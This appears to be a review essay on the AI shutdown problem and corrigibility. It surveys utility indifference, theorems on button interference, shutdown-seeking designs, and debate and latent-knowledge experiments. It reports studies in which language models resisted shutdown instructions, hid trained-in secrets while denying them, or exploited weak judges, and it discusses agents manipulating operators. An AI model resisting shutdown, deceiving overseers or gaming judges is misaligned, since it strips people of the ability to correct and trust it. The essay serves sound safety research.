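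Even without these failures, indifference would be a weak safeguard, because it gives the agent no reason either to interfere with the button or to leave it alone. If two actions are equally good for the agent's work and one of them blocks the button, the formula ranks them equally. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, notes that when an agent is always kept exactly indifferent, its preferred action will often be undefined.

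### What Soares and colleagues concluded

In 2015, Soares and colleagues concluded that no known solution met all five requirements. They were right that counterfactual reasoning might stop the agent from managing the news. They were more doubtful that it would solve the problem of machines that ignore the button, and that doubt also looks justified, since the causal version fixes that problem only by dropping the correction term.

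This repair makes the fifth requirement harder to interpret. The agent that spends 1 to make its machines stop is no longer doing its normal work as well as it could. Soares and colleagues had already noticed this tension and asked how much an agent should give up to preserve its ability to shut down. They didn't think it should do so "at all costs", because it might then waste resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. In the causal version, whoever sets the weights decides how much the agent should give up. Carey and Everitt's guarantee needs a large penalty for disobedience, which makes excessive checking more likely.

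Soares and colleagues suspected that no simple combination of U_N and U_S in this form could meet all the requirements. They suggested that a solution might have to abandon utility maximisation, though they didn't know what could replace it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) later proved a result related to their suspicion for agents that maximise a single reward.

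## Which assumption do the shutdown failures count against?

The causal version of utility indifference fixed two failures of the original formula but introduced others. Researchers could spend years revising the formula and finding new failures without learning whether a good formula exists. A theorem can show that every agent that meets certain conditions will interfere with its shutdown button. A safe agent must then break at least one of those conditions, so researchers can instead ask which one a useful agent could do without.

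*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems that cover more kinds of agent than the 2015 results, which applied only to agents that maximise expected utility.

### Three theorems about the button

In the first theorem, an agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Its choice changes the chance of a press and nothing else. The theorem covers any agent that meets six conditions:

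1. Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what other options it has.
2. It thinks at least one step ahead.
3. It doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens as a result.
4. If two outcomes are equally good, it doesn't mind moving probability from one to the other.
5. If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
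6. If it prefers A to B, it prefers a higher chance of getting A instead of B.

Such an agent will reliably try to prevent a button press if it would rather keep running, and to cause one if it would rather shut down. The proof works because tampering doesn't change how good either outcome is, so the agent picks the action that makes the better outcome more likely.

This leaves open whether the agent has any preference about the button. The second theorem shows that it is hard for a useful agent to have no such preference. It keeps conditions 1 and 5 and adds *completeness*, which means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or considers them exactly equal in value.

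Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it can discover between zero and five before either an early or a late shutdown. To be useful, it has to prefer more facts to fewer when the shutdown time is the same. If it considers three facts and an early shutdown as good as two facts and a late one, it must prefer four facts and an early shutdown to two facts and a late one. By the same reasoning, each early outcome can tie with at most one late outcome, so the agent has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs of an early and a late outcome.

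Interfering with a button usually takes time and resources, which might deter the agent. The third theorem shows why patience weakens this deterrent. If an agent would give up 50 facts today to discover 101 tomorrow, it would also give up 50 facts today to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering those 101. The more patient the agent is, the more it will give up to prevent shutdown. The theorem doesn't establish what interference requires in practice, so an impatient agent might still leave the button alone.

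Thornley examined the conditions and found none that developers could clearly train a useful agent to violate while keeping it safe. The third condition looks easiest to drop, since developers could train an agent to dislike tampering. But an agent can tamper in many ways, such as by building a decoy button, making threats or getting another agent to help, and training might teach it to avoid only the ways its developers thought of. An unusually large opportunity might also outweigh its dislike of tampering.

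Thorstad objects that the first theorem describes an agent nobody has asked to shut down. A dog may want to eat something disgusting it finds on a walk, but still drop it when its owner says so. Similarly, a request to shut down is evidence that something has gone wrong, and an agent that cares about people's wishes may expect worse results from ignoring it. The agent may also be much more averse to tampering after someone has asked it to stop.

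This is a good objection to treating the theorem as proof that AI systems will resist shutdown. It is less useful to a designer, who wants a shutdown button for the case where the agent *doesn't* care enough about people's wishes. Thorstad replies that an agent can fall well short of perfect alignment and still heed an urgent warning about a catastrophe. Whether real agents would do so depends on their training, so the theorem can't settle this.

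### Indifference and sensible bets

Another proof concerns indifference itself, whatever formula a designer uses to produce it. It depends on two conditions that both sound reasonable.

- *Weak indifference*: if option A has higher expected utility than option B when someone presses the button, and also when nobody does, the agent prefers A. It won't give up utility just to make a press more or less likely.
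- *Sane pure bets*: if two options make a press equally likely, the agent prefers the one with higher expected utility.

No agent can satisfy both conditions in every situation without having circular preferences. Suppose an agent can either alarm people, which makes them 90% likely to press the shutdown button, or reassure them, which makes them 10% likely to press it. The agent also has to bet on whether someone will press the button. A winning bet pays 1 and a losing bet pays nothing, but betting on the more likely result costs 0.1.

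| Option | Utility if pressed | Utility if not pressed | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm people, bet on a press | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| Alarm people, bet against a press | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Reassure people, bet against a press | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Reassure people, bet on a press | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The agent must prefer the first row to the second, because the chance of a press is the same and the first has higher expected utility. It must prefer the second to the third, because the second is better by 0.1 whether or not anyone presses the button. For the same two reasons, it must prefer the third to the fourth and the fourth to the first, so its preferences form a cycle.

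A similar example exists for any utility function that ranks at least one outcome above another. An agent that never gives up utility to influence the button must therefore make some bad bets. Under the 2015 formula, these can be extreme. For example, an agent that wants paperclips will accept a bet that creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if somebody does. It will accept even if a press is almost certain, because the correction cancels the loss. The bad bets Taylor found in the causal version also fit this pattern.

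The proof doesn't establish how bad the bets have to be, or that a safe agent should satisfy both conditions. Suppose a medical AI could raise human intelligence through careful studies, or release a virus that does it sooner and also makes people unwilling ever to press the button. If people are also unlikely to press it during the studies, a press is equally unlikely under both plans. An agent that always makes sane pure bets would then have to release the virus. Designers may therefore want an agent that breaks this condition, as long as it does so in a limited and predictable way.

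### Giving up complete preferences

Thornley has explored dropping the completeness assumption. Someone choosing between a job in Oslo and one in Lisbon may have no preference, and a slightly higher salary in Oslo may not change that. If the two jobs were exactly equal in value, any raise in Oslo would make that job preferable. A *preferential gap* is a lack of preference that remains after a small improvement to one of the options.

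In the resulting design, an agent has a preference between two outcomes only if it shuts down at the same time in both. For example, it prefers five facts to four if shutdown is equally early in both cases, but has no preference between four facts with an early shutdown and five with a late one. The second theorem doesn't apply to this design, because the agent can have many preferences about its work without having any about when it shuts down.

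The agent also needs a rule for uncertain outcomes. It prefers option A to option B if A has at least as high an expected utility for every possible shutdown time, and a higher one for at least one shutdown time. Suppose the agent can block the button by giving up 1 unit of utility.

| Option | Chance of early shutdown | Utility if early | Utility if late | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
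| Leave the button alone | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Block the button | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An ordinary agent blocks the button, because blocking has an expected value of 1.8 and leaving it alone has an expected value of 1.2. The new agent leaves the button alone, because it then gets 1 instead of 0 if it shuts down early and 3 instead of 2 if it shuts down late. It places no value on making a late shutdown more likely, so even a small loss deters it from blocking the button.

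The design does less well against the older counterexamples. In one, an agent builds an arm that presses the button whenever a coin lands tails. Suppose the agent can collect its winnings only if it is still running. The arm still makes a late shutdown good news for the agent, because it then knows that the coin landed heads. If building the arm carries a penalty even when the agent shuts down early, the rule neither favours nor forbids building it. If there is no penalty, the rule favours building it.

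The agent could also still build machines that ignore the button. It counts only what it achieves before it shuts down, so damage that those machines do afterwards doesn't deter it. Part of the progress comes from Thornley's narrower definition of the shutdown problem, which, unlike that of Soares and colleagues, doesn't require an agent to repair its button or to build only machines that obey it.

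The most serious objection is that an agent trained to be neutral about how long it runs may not be very useful. Thorstad describes an agent that has two steps to collect coins on a grid but can press a button to get three more steps, which would let it collect a second coin. An ordinary agent presses the button, while the neutral agent does so only about half the time and would do the same if the extra steps were worth a thousand coins.

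Thorstad compares this to a person who reasons that they will be richer if they don't pay their taxes, whether or not they go to jail. The person ignores that not paying makes jail more likely, just as the neutral agent ignores its ability to get more time.

A supporter can reply that this neutrality keeps the agent from trying to control its shutdown button. An agent that would work to run longer so that it could collect a thousand more coins would also have a reason to prevent a shutdown that would make it lose a thousand coins. Neutrality seems an acceptable drawback when people decide how long an agent runs, but it could be a large one for an agent that has to manage a long project by itself. Critics have also worried that someone could exploit an agent with preferential gaps through a series of bad trades. The agent can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one it has already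 turned down.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues for incomplete preferences, using a game in which a robot tries to satisfy a person's preferences and can block or cause its own shutdown. With non-Archimedean utilities, no amount of one good can make up for losing another. The next design gets a similar effect with ordinary numbers.

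### Ranking safety above the task

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Aran Nayebi proves that no single reward can meet all five of the 2015 requirements across a class of environments where shutting down earns nothing and catastrophes earn a positive reward. The agent can also rewrite its reward to be more than twice as high as anything it could otherwise earn. These assumptions make the result fairly unsurprising, and the proof doesn't show what happens when the reward is less badly wrong.

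Nayebi then gives the agent five goals, in order of importance: wait for a person's approval before acting, keep its off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects, and do its task well. The weights on these goals are far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for a safety failure.

Suppose the task can score between −10 and 10. The theorem for a single decision then allows weights of 43, 23, 22, 21 and 1. On the first goal, waiting scores +1 and acting without approval scores −1, so skipping approval loses the agent 2 × 43 = 86 points. It can't gain anything on the second goal, because waiting leaves the switch intact. Going from the worst to the best possible score on the other three goals would gain it only 44 + 21 + 20 = 85 points.

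This design deals with the old counterexamples more directly than the previous one. It has no correction term for the agent to exploit, and the agent loses points if it changes the chance that someone can shut it down. The agent also passes its goals on to any agents it creates, but only because the model defines creating an agent as copying those goals, so the agent doesn't have to choose to build obedient machines.

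Although the paper contrasts the design with a single reward, the agent still maximises one weighted sum. The design gives up the premise of Thornley's first theorem that the agent doesn't care about tampering in itself, so Thornley's two worries about training such an agent apply. The ranking helps with the worry that the agent's dislike of tampering will be too weak, since the task has a maximum score, but it doesn't ensure that the agent has learned the right concept of truth or of a working switch.

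A less obvious difficulty is that the guarantee for agents that act repeatedly covers only very impatient ones. Let γ be the value the agent places on a reward one step from now, as a fraction of the same reward today. Let w be the weight on avoiding irreversible effects, and W the sum of all the weights, with the task's weight multiplied by its highest score. The theorem assumes that

margin protecting the fourth goal > 2Wγ/(1 − γ).

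That margin is less than w. Three goals have larger weights than w, so W is more than 4w. The assumption can therefore hold only if w > 8wγ/(1 − γ), so γ must be below 1/9. An agent that values tomorrow's results at less than a ninth of today's could hardly carry out a long project. This is another form of the conflict between patience and safety in Thornley's third theorem.

A supporter could reply that only the proof needs the assumption, and that a more patient agent might behave just as well. The theorem for a single decision doesn't need it. But even in that case, the best policy is always to wait for approval, so the design is useful only to the extent that a person can judge each proposed action. For actions that people can't judge, the problem that ELK and debate were meant to solve remains.

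### An agent that wants to shut down

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, drop the requirement that an agent have no reason to cause its shutdown button to be pressed. They would give an AI system the single final goal of shutting down and put obstacles in its way that people remove once it has done some useful work. For example, they might lock the button in a safe with a cryptographic code. If the system learned to hack, it would use that ability to open the safe and shut itself down, so the button would also work as a tripwire.

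In Thornley's terms, this agent always prefers that the shutdown button be pressed, and it is designed to try to cause a press. It has no reason to jam the button, and because it has no second goal, there is no correction for it to exploit by managing the news.

Goldstein and Robinson also expect a shutdown-seeking agent to build safe machines. They argue that it would worry, as people do, that its creations might learn the wrong goal, so it would make them seek shutdown too. This argument is less convincing, because people have to live with what they build, while the agent only needs its machines to behave until it has shut down.

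The main objection, which Soares and colleagues had already raised, is that such an agent would manipulate or frighten people into pressing the button. For example, an AI system meant to draw cute animals might draw disturbing ones to get itself shut down. Goldstein and Robinson reply that people could switch it off, change its environment and try again. They also suggest a "slow shutdown", which would leave a misbehaving system with just enough computing power to keep running but not enough to do anything. Misbehaving would then be a worse way to get shut down than doing the work. They argue that the objection is decisive only if nobody can design suitable obstacles.

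This reply works well for disturbing pictures, but less well for a system that could do serious harm before anyone reacted, because the most harmful threat might also be the most persuasive. People could let such a system shut down as soon as it tried to, but then it would never do any work. Goldstein and Robinson also acknowledge that the system may resist attempts to give it a different goal, so their proposal offers a system that stops, which is less than one that people can correct.

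### Three readings of the record

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who co-wrote the 2015 paper, think the failures are a sign of a deep problem. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reprints their account from the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They held workshops with mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, and "nobody came up with a really good idea." They argue that if there were a natural way to build an agent that lets people correct it, a simple version should have appeared in toy models.

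They call corrigibility "anti-natural" because solving hard problems means finding ways around obstacles, and a programmer's safeguards are obstacles too. They expect that trying to make an AI system both very capable and very corrigible will probably ruin one quality or both.

They claim less about the workshops than this conclusion might suggest. They write that the failures do "not mean that the territory has been exhausted" and that the world has put far less effort into this problem than into string theory. A few workshops, probably among people who framed the problem in similar ways, are weak evidence that no solution exists. The argument about obstacles is stronger, but it doesn't depend on any of the failed formulas.

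Koen Holtman, who has written several papers on corrigible agents, thinks the 2015 paper started a myth that corrigibility is extremely hard. He points out that the paper proved that one approach fails, not that all do. In his view, the paper was wrong to condition on whether someone presses the button instead of using a causal counterfactual. He says his own papers work out Armstrong's indifference methods in full, with proofs, and he considers the technical problem mostly solved.

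Holtman is right about what the paper proved, and a causal counterfactual does stop the agent from managing the news. But, as Taylor described, it also leads the agent to make bad bets and gives it a reason to stop people from using bombs, so the problem is "mostly solved" only if we leave out those failures. Critics also objected that Holtman's results assume a known environment in which a designer can already point to the event "someone presses the button" inside the agent's model of the world. That is easy in a toy model, but the ontology mismatch from ELK makes it hard in a trained network. Holtman agrees that we can still only speculate about how hard it will be to make a real, highly capable system corrigible.

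A third group thinks the narrow problem of switching an agent between two goals is solved and the hard part is something else. One reader of Yudkowsky and Soares's account thought of a solution within minutes, then found that it closely matched Armstrong's method with a known improvement. Suppose Bob is walking to Tower Bridge in London and earns £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. If someone presses a button, he has to go to St Paul's Cathedral instead. The button then calculates how long each journey would take from where he is and adjusts his pay so that he expects to earn the same as before. If he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, he gets an extra £10.

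Bob has no reason to press the button or to guard it. Because the adjustment depends on his actual position and the traffic at that moment, he can't gain by arranging for a press when things go badly. But this solution covers only the switch itself. Bob loses nothing if his destination changes, so he won't spend even one extra minute on a route that passes near both places. For the same reason, an AI system with his goals wouldn't put any resources into machines that obey the button.

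Some in this group think the hard part is training, because even a designer with a perfect utility function wouldn't know how to get a network to adopt it. Others blame the assumption that capable agents maximise expected utility. A commenter on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* argues that people, companies and language models don't behave this way, partly because computation always takes resources, and that building the assumption into a toy model can make an ordinary problem unsolvable. Another commenter replies that expected utility theory is still the best available and that its flaws don't justify discarding everything it implies.

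### One formula, one kind of agent or any controllable AI

The evidence is strongest against the original formula, which fails on examples that anyone can check. The proof about bets extends part of this result to any agent that never gives up utility to influence its button, because such an agent must bet badly in some situations.

The failures count against the assumption that a designer can take a goal written without any thought of shutdown, add a term that makes the agent indifferent to the button, and otherwise leave the goal as it was. They don't refute expected-utility agents in general. Nayebi's agent maximises a weighted sum, and an agent that maximises its chance of shutting down would have no reason to guard its button. Both utility functions refer to shutdown directly. The third reading therefore fits the record best, though its supporters should count obedient machines as part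 of the unsolved problem.

The record is only weak evidence about whether people can control highly capable AI systems at all. Yudkowsky and Soares can point out that each of the three designs makes the agent less useful. One agent won't try to get more time, another has to wait for approval, and the third may stop before it has done any work. We would expect this if corrigibility conflicts with capability, but almost any restriction on an agent makes it less useful in some way. Their view depends on the conflict getting worse as agents become more capable. Thornley's third theorem gives some support for this, since it shows that more patient agents will give up more to control their shutdown buttons, but it covers only agents with complete preferences.

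Max Harms, who works at the same institute as Yudkowsky and Soares, is also pessimistic but proposes making corrigibility an AI system's only goal. According to the notes to Rob Wiblin's 2025 interview with Harms, essentially nobody had tested the idea in practice.

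## Do these counterexamples appear in trained AI systems?

Most of the counterexamples described so far are stories or theorems. The SmartVault and the agent that connects its shutdown button to a coin are both imaginary. A developer could reasonably object that such cases may never occur. If no trained model ever becomes a human simulator, it hardly matters that no known training method rules one out.

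### Is the worst-case standard too strict?

Christiano and colleagues raised this objection themselves in 2021, asking why they should work on problems that "may never arise" instead of on existing AI. They replied that a method might break down once AI systems can outsmart people, and they also defended their simple test cases. Real predictors are much messier than a Bayes net, but the researchers expected this to make honest reporters harder to train, if anything. It would also be odd for a method to work on a messy network but fail on a tidy one, where people can at least describe what an honest reporter would do.

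This is a good answer to the complaint that the cases are too simple, but a weaker one to the complaint that ARC chose them too carefully, because a real network might lack one of the nine features on ARC's list.

Thorstad makes a related complaint about a 2023 theorem on shutdown by Krakovna and Kramar. They treat every reward function that fits an agent's training as equally likely to be the one it learned. They then construct new situations in which most of those functions favour staying switched on, provided the agent is patient enough. Thorstad replies that training affects what agents do in new situations. An agent that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, even if it has never seen an albino snake.

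By the same reasoning, a reporter that is honest wherever people can check might stay honest where they can't. But a human simulator, which says what people would conclude, also generalises sensibly, and learning to do that from human labels is as natural as learning to say what is true. Thorstad's argument is a good reason to doubt that training picks at random among everything that fits the data, but it isn't enough to predict which of these two behaviours a model will learn.

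A method with a known counterexample should keep working as models improve if the critics of the standard are right, but it may work well for years and then fail if ARC is right. Success on today's models is consistent with both views, so experiments are more informative when they come close to the conditions of a counterexample or show how results change as models become more capable.

### Models that keep secrets

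Researchers struggle to tell whether a method has recovered what a model knows unless they already know the answer, so some plant the knowledge themselves. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt, so the model had to infer it from the hints. The researchers recovered the word both by prompting the model and by examining its internal activity.

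Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) then built three kinds of secret-keeping model for *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. One again hid a word, such as "gold". Another followed coded instructions in its prompt, such as replying in Polish, but wouldn't reveal them. The third learned from its training examples whether its user was a man or a woman and gave advice to match, but denied knowing the user's gender. A smaller model, acting as an auditor, then tried to guess each secret.

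With the best methods, the auditor identified the coded instructions and the user's gender more than 90% of the time, even though the models denied knowing anything when asked directly. In one method, researchers write the beginning of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and let the model finish it. These success rates are slightly less impressive than they look, because guessing would give the right gender half the time and the auditor had five guesses at each coded instruction. No method worked well at first on direct questions about the secret word, though asking for the word in another language helped.

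Examining the models' internal activity also helped, but less. A model can refuse to answer a question without using the secret, in which case its activity may contain little trace of it. In an earlier draft, the narrow training had biased the model's activity towards the secret word, which gave these methods a large but unrealistic advantage in finding it. The researchers corrected this by adding ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data. This is a small example of what ARC worries about, a method that works because of an accidental feature of the model.

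Planted knowledge is a much easier case than an ontology mismatch, in which the model's concepts have no human equivalent. "Gold" and "the user is a woman" are human concepts that the models could easily have put into words, so the task was to get past a refusal. The auditor also knew what kind of secret to look for. A human simulator doesn't refuse to answer, and having it finish the sentence "My secret is:" wouldn't make it translate its concepts into human terms. Cywiński and colleagues also note that secrets which arise naturally, over several stages of training, may be spread more widely through a model and be harder to find.

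A closer test would train a reporter on labels from people who lack some of the relevant facts, then test it on cases where those people would be wrong. If the reporter answered correctly, training would have found something like a direct translator, at least for that kind of knowledge. If it repeated the people's mistakes, the human simulator would be an observed failure as well as a hypothetical one. Neither result would settle the core assumption that at least one practical strategy works whatever form the knowledge takes, because a success would cover only one form of knowledge and a failure would cover only one strategy.

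### Debates between language models

Experiments on debate before 2025 gave mixed results. Debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not significantly outperform having the judge answer alone, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025).

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested the harder case, where the judge sees everything. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle. The same model, acting as a critic, then agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model, the judge, decided whether it was right. The judge's score was the average of how well it identified right solutions and how well it identified wrong ones. Adding the critic raised this score by 14 to 16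 points for three of the five pairs of models, although one of those gains fell to 7 points with a simpler prompt. It made no measurable difference for the other two pairs.

The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its criticisms instead of just summarising them. In the two pairs without a gain, the critic was about as good as the weaker judge. Debate relies on equally capable debaters finding each other's flaws, and these two pairs suggest that equal ability may not be enough in practice, even when nobody is trying to hide the flaw.

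However, the experiment wasn't designed to produce obfuscated arguments and gave them little chance to appear. Removing the later rounds made no measurable difference, so nearly all the benefit came from a single criticism. A critic can often refute a faulty program with one input on which it fails, which is the kind of obvious flaw that an obfuscated argument lacks.

Debate can also help people. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), judges of disputed factual claims were more accurate after a debate than after hearing from a single AI adviser. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people read short debates about little-known scientific and technical developments. About half the judges started with a mistaken view of the subject. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while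 a single adviser arguing for one side produced no improvement. The judges had only two answers, so even after debate they still chose the false one about 42% of the time.

With weaker AI models as judges, the results varied. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also put judges into panels to discuss their verdicts. When the judges on a panel were alike, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. More diverse panels showed the opposite pattern.

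The main evidence about judges' cognitive biases comes from another October 2026 study, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues generated 68 debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of them, one side relied on a fallacy, repeated the first impression it had created, used needless jargon or made its argument longer. That side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. Among 369 participants, these rhetorical tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

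The effect of each individual trick was too uncertain to be statistically significant. Liu and colleagues also kept only tricks that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so an average debate might contain less effective ones. Only one side used a trick in each debate, and the effects might partly cancel out if training taught both debaters the same tricks.

Even so, this is a problem for debate, though a different one from the obfuscated arguments problem. In the detective stories, the judge can be misled even if the other debater knows exactly what is wrong, so the problem would remain even if every false argument had a flaw that was easy to find. This counts against the assumption in Buhl and colleagues' safety case that human judges don't make large systematic errors.

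In these studies, the researchers prompted existing models to debate but didn't train them to win. Obfuscated arguments seem more likely to appear under training, because training would reward a debater that stumbled on one. Carro and colleagues mention two training experiments from 2026. In one, training with a weaker judge improved accuracy on math problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. In the other, debate training reduced reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing what its developers wanted.

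A direct test would be to train debaters on difficult questions with known answers, then have experts look for the flaws in every false argument that won. If neither the losing debater nor the experts could find them, obfuscated arguments would be a practical problem, and their frequency would show how serious it was. If the flaws were easy to find, that would support using debate on similar questions, though it could also mean that the models hadn't yet learned to build better false arguments.

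### Training agents not to care when they shut down

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tried to train agents with a form of incomplete preferences, so that they have no preference about when they shut down. An agent plays the same short game 32 times and can't remember earlier rounds. In each round it can collect coins, and it can press a button to make the game last longer. Its reward for a coin of value c in round i is

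λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where a is the number of earlier rounds in which it chose the same length of game, k is the number of lengths available, m is the most it could collect at that length and λ is 0.9. Suppose there are two lengths and the agent chose the long game in all of the first ten rounds. In round 11, the first part of the formula multiplies its reward by 0.59 for another long game and by 1.69 for a short one. Since the agent can't remember its choices, it does best by picking a length at random and then collecting as much as it can.

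In grid worlds they hadn't seen before, the agents collected 11–18% more of what was available at their chosen length than agents with an ordinary reward did. The researchers also trained two small language models in a similar way. A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* tests whether these models would give up points to make an early shutdown less likely. Training reduced the average probability of doing so from 62% to 30% for one model and from 42% to 23% for the other. Giving up points was each model's most likely choice on more than half the questions before training and on less than 1% afterwards.

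The training questions contained no gambles of this kind, so what the models learned carried over to a new situation. But an agent that fitted the theory would *never* give up points for this purpose. One model also overgeneralized and became less likely to delay shutdown even when delaying would have improved its score at every length. Both models were only answering multiple-choice questions about imaginary shutdowns.

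The design is supposed to be a failsafe for an agent whose other goals have gone wrong. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that it wouldn't be a good one if training an agent to be reliably neutral is as hard as giving it the right goals. They hope neutrality will be easier to train because a developer can see exactly when an agent shuts down and reward it accordingly.

### How often models resist shutdown

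Schlatter and others gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that they were about to be shut down. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate of resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over any other instruction reduced its rate to 2%.

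Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which anything other than immediate compliance counted as a failure.

| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Runs without immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 93% |
| To allow shutdown if a warning appeared | 16% |
| That allowing shutdown took priority over the task | 0% |
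| The same, and that a newer model would replace it | 0% |
| To shut down only after finishing the task | 0% |

Each rate comes from 1,000 runs. If the model had been trying to survive, the threat of replacement should have made it resist more. The Google DeepMind researchers concluded that the model was probably trying to finish its task and wasn't sure which instruction mattered more. It also often considered whether the shutdown warning was part of the puzzle.

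*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted requests to stop into recordings of AI agents doing programming work. It tested seven newer models and let them check whether each request came from an authorised operator. The models failed to comply in 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of cases on three sets of tasks. The highest failure rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on one set, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%.

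When the models had no way to check requests, Fable 5's rate on one set rose from 0% to 23%, and Qwen's rose to 47.5%. Some of this caution is useful, because a model that obeys every request will also obey a fake one. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which seldom ignored a real request, stopped for 26 of 32 fake ones that the researchers had hidden in files.

Doubts about a request can't explain all the failures, however, because in the tests based on real developers' conversations, 61% of them came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Models often wrote that the task came first or that they had nearly finished, though the stated reason may not be the real one. On all three sets of tasks, they were most likely to stop when told that the task had been cancelled and there was nothing left to finish.

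This looks more like the result of ordinary training to complete tasks than of a fixed goal of staying switched on. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post objected that the distinction matters less than it seems. In the commenter's view, a model that avoids shutdown because it couldn't otherwise finish its task is already reasoning in the way theorists have warned about, and a clear instruction only outweighs that reasoning for now. One of the researchers replied that instruction-following and the goal of finishing one particular task were enough to explain the results, without any general tendency towards self-preservation.

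The commenter is right that the reasoning is similar. Thornley's first theorem also starts with an agent that would rather keep running. But the theorem describes an agent with stable preferences, while a slightly different instruction can almost completely change what these models do. The results are even less relevant to utility indifference. Nobody had given these models a correction term, so they couldn't fail in the ways Soares and colleagues described.

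To test that assumption, researchers would have to train agents to maximise a corrected utility function, then let them bet on the button or build other machines. If such an agent made the predicted bad bets, the formula would have failed in practice as well as in theory. If it didn't, training probably hadn't produced the intended utility function, because the mathematics would still hold. Successfully training agents with incomplete preferences would show that developers can avoid the theorems by building a different kind of agent, but it wouldn't repair the original formula.

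### Why success on present models isn't enough

A series of successful tests puts an upper limit on a method's likely failure rate, but only under the conditions tested. If a model complies in all 1,000 runs, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.3%. A company that made a million similar requests could still see up to about 3,000 failures. More successful runs would lower that limit, but we still wouldn't know how a different model would behave.

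The evidence that oversight gets harder as models improve is inconsistent. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study of four oversight games in which every method succeeded less often as the system under oversight grew stronger. But in their own experiment, debate helped only the most capable pairs of models. In the maths experiment, the most capable models resisted shutdown most often, while in the later study some of the most capable models had the lowest rates of resistance. The two shutdown experiments differ too much to show a trend.

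A more basic difficulty is that the systems in these counterexamples, such as human simulators and debaters who use obfuscated arguments, could pass many of the tests people would give them. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent would count as fully compliant in their tests if it manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop.

Good results on current models are still a reason to use a method on those models, and they should make us less worried about failures that the tests could have detected. But answering a worst-case counterexample requires fixing the method or showing that the case can't arise, as happened with Christiano's atom-by-atom simulation.

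## When is a fix progress, and when does it only narrow the claim?

Researchers can save almost any approach from a counterexample by changing enough of it. They may learn why the approach failed, or they may only move the failure elsewhere or claim less for the approach. Philosophers of science and mathematics have long argued about how to tell these outcomes apart, and some of their tools work well on ELK, debate and the shutdown problem.

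### Finding the assumption at fault

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that nobody can test a hypothesis in physics by itself. To predict a planet's path from Newton's theory, an astronomer also has to assume how many other planets there are, how heavy they are and how telescopes work. If the prediction fails, the theory or at least one of these assumptions is false, but in Duhem's words, "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed."

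The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates this with two planets. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. This led them to Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also disagreed with the theory, they tried the same repair by proposing a planet called Vulcan, between Mercury and the Sun. Vulcan didn't exist, and nobody could explain Mercury's orbit properly until Einstein's general theory of relativity.

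Duhem's problem hardly affects the original utility-indifference formula, because the formula is a mathematical definition and arithmetic is enough to show that it rewards the agent for managing the news. An ELK counterexample depends on many more assumptions about, for example, how large the predictor is, how much computation translation takes, and which reporter gradient descent finds. A supporter can blame any of these assumptions, but should have a reason for choosing one. Laudan, in *Demystifying Underdetermination*, warns against treating every logically possible way of saving a hypothesis as a reasonable one.

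### Three ways to save a theorem

The philosopher Imre Lakatos studied how mathematicians respond to counterexamples. His main example was the conjecture that for any polyhedron, a solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. For a cube, this gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cube-shaped cavity inside it has twice as many corners, edges and faces, so it gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

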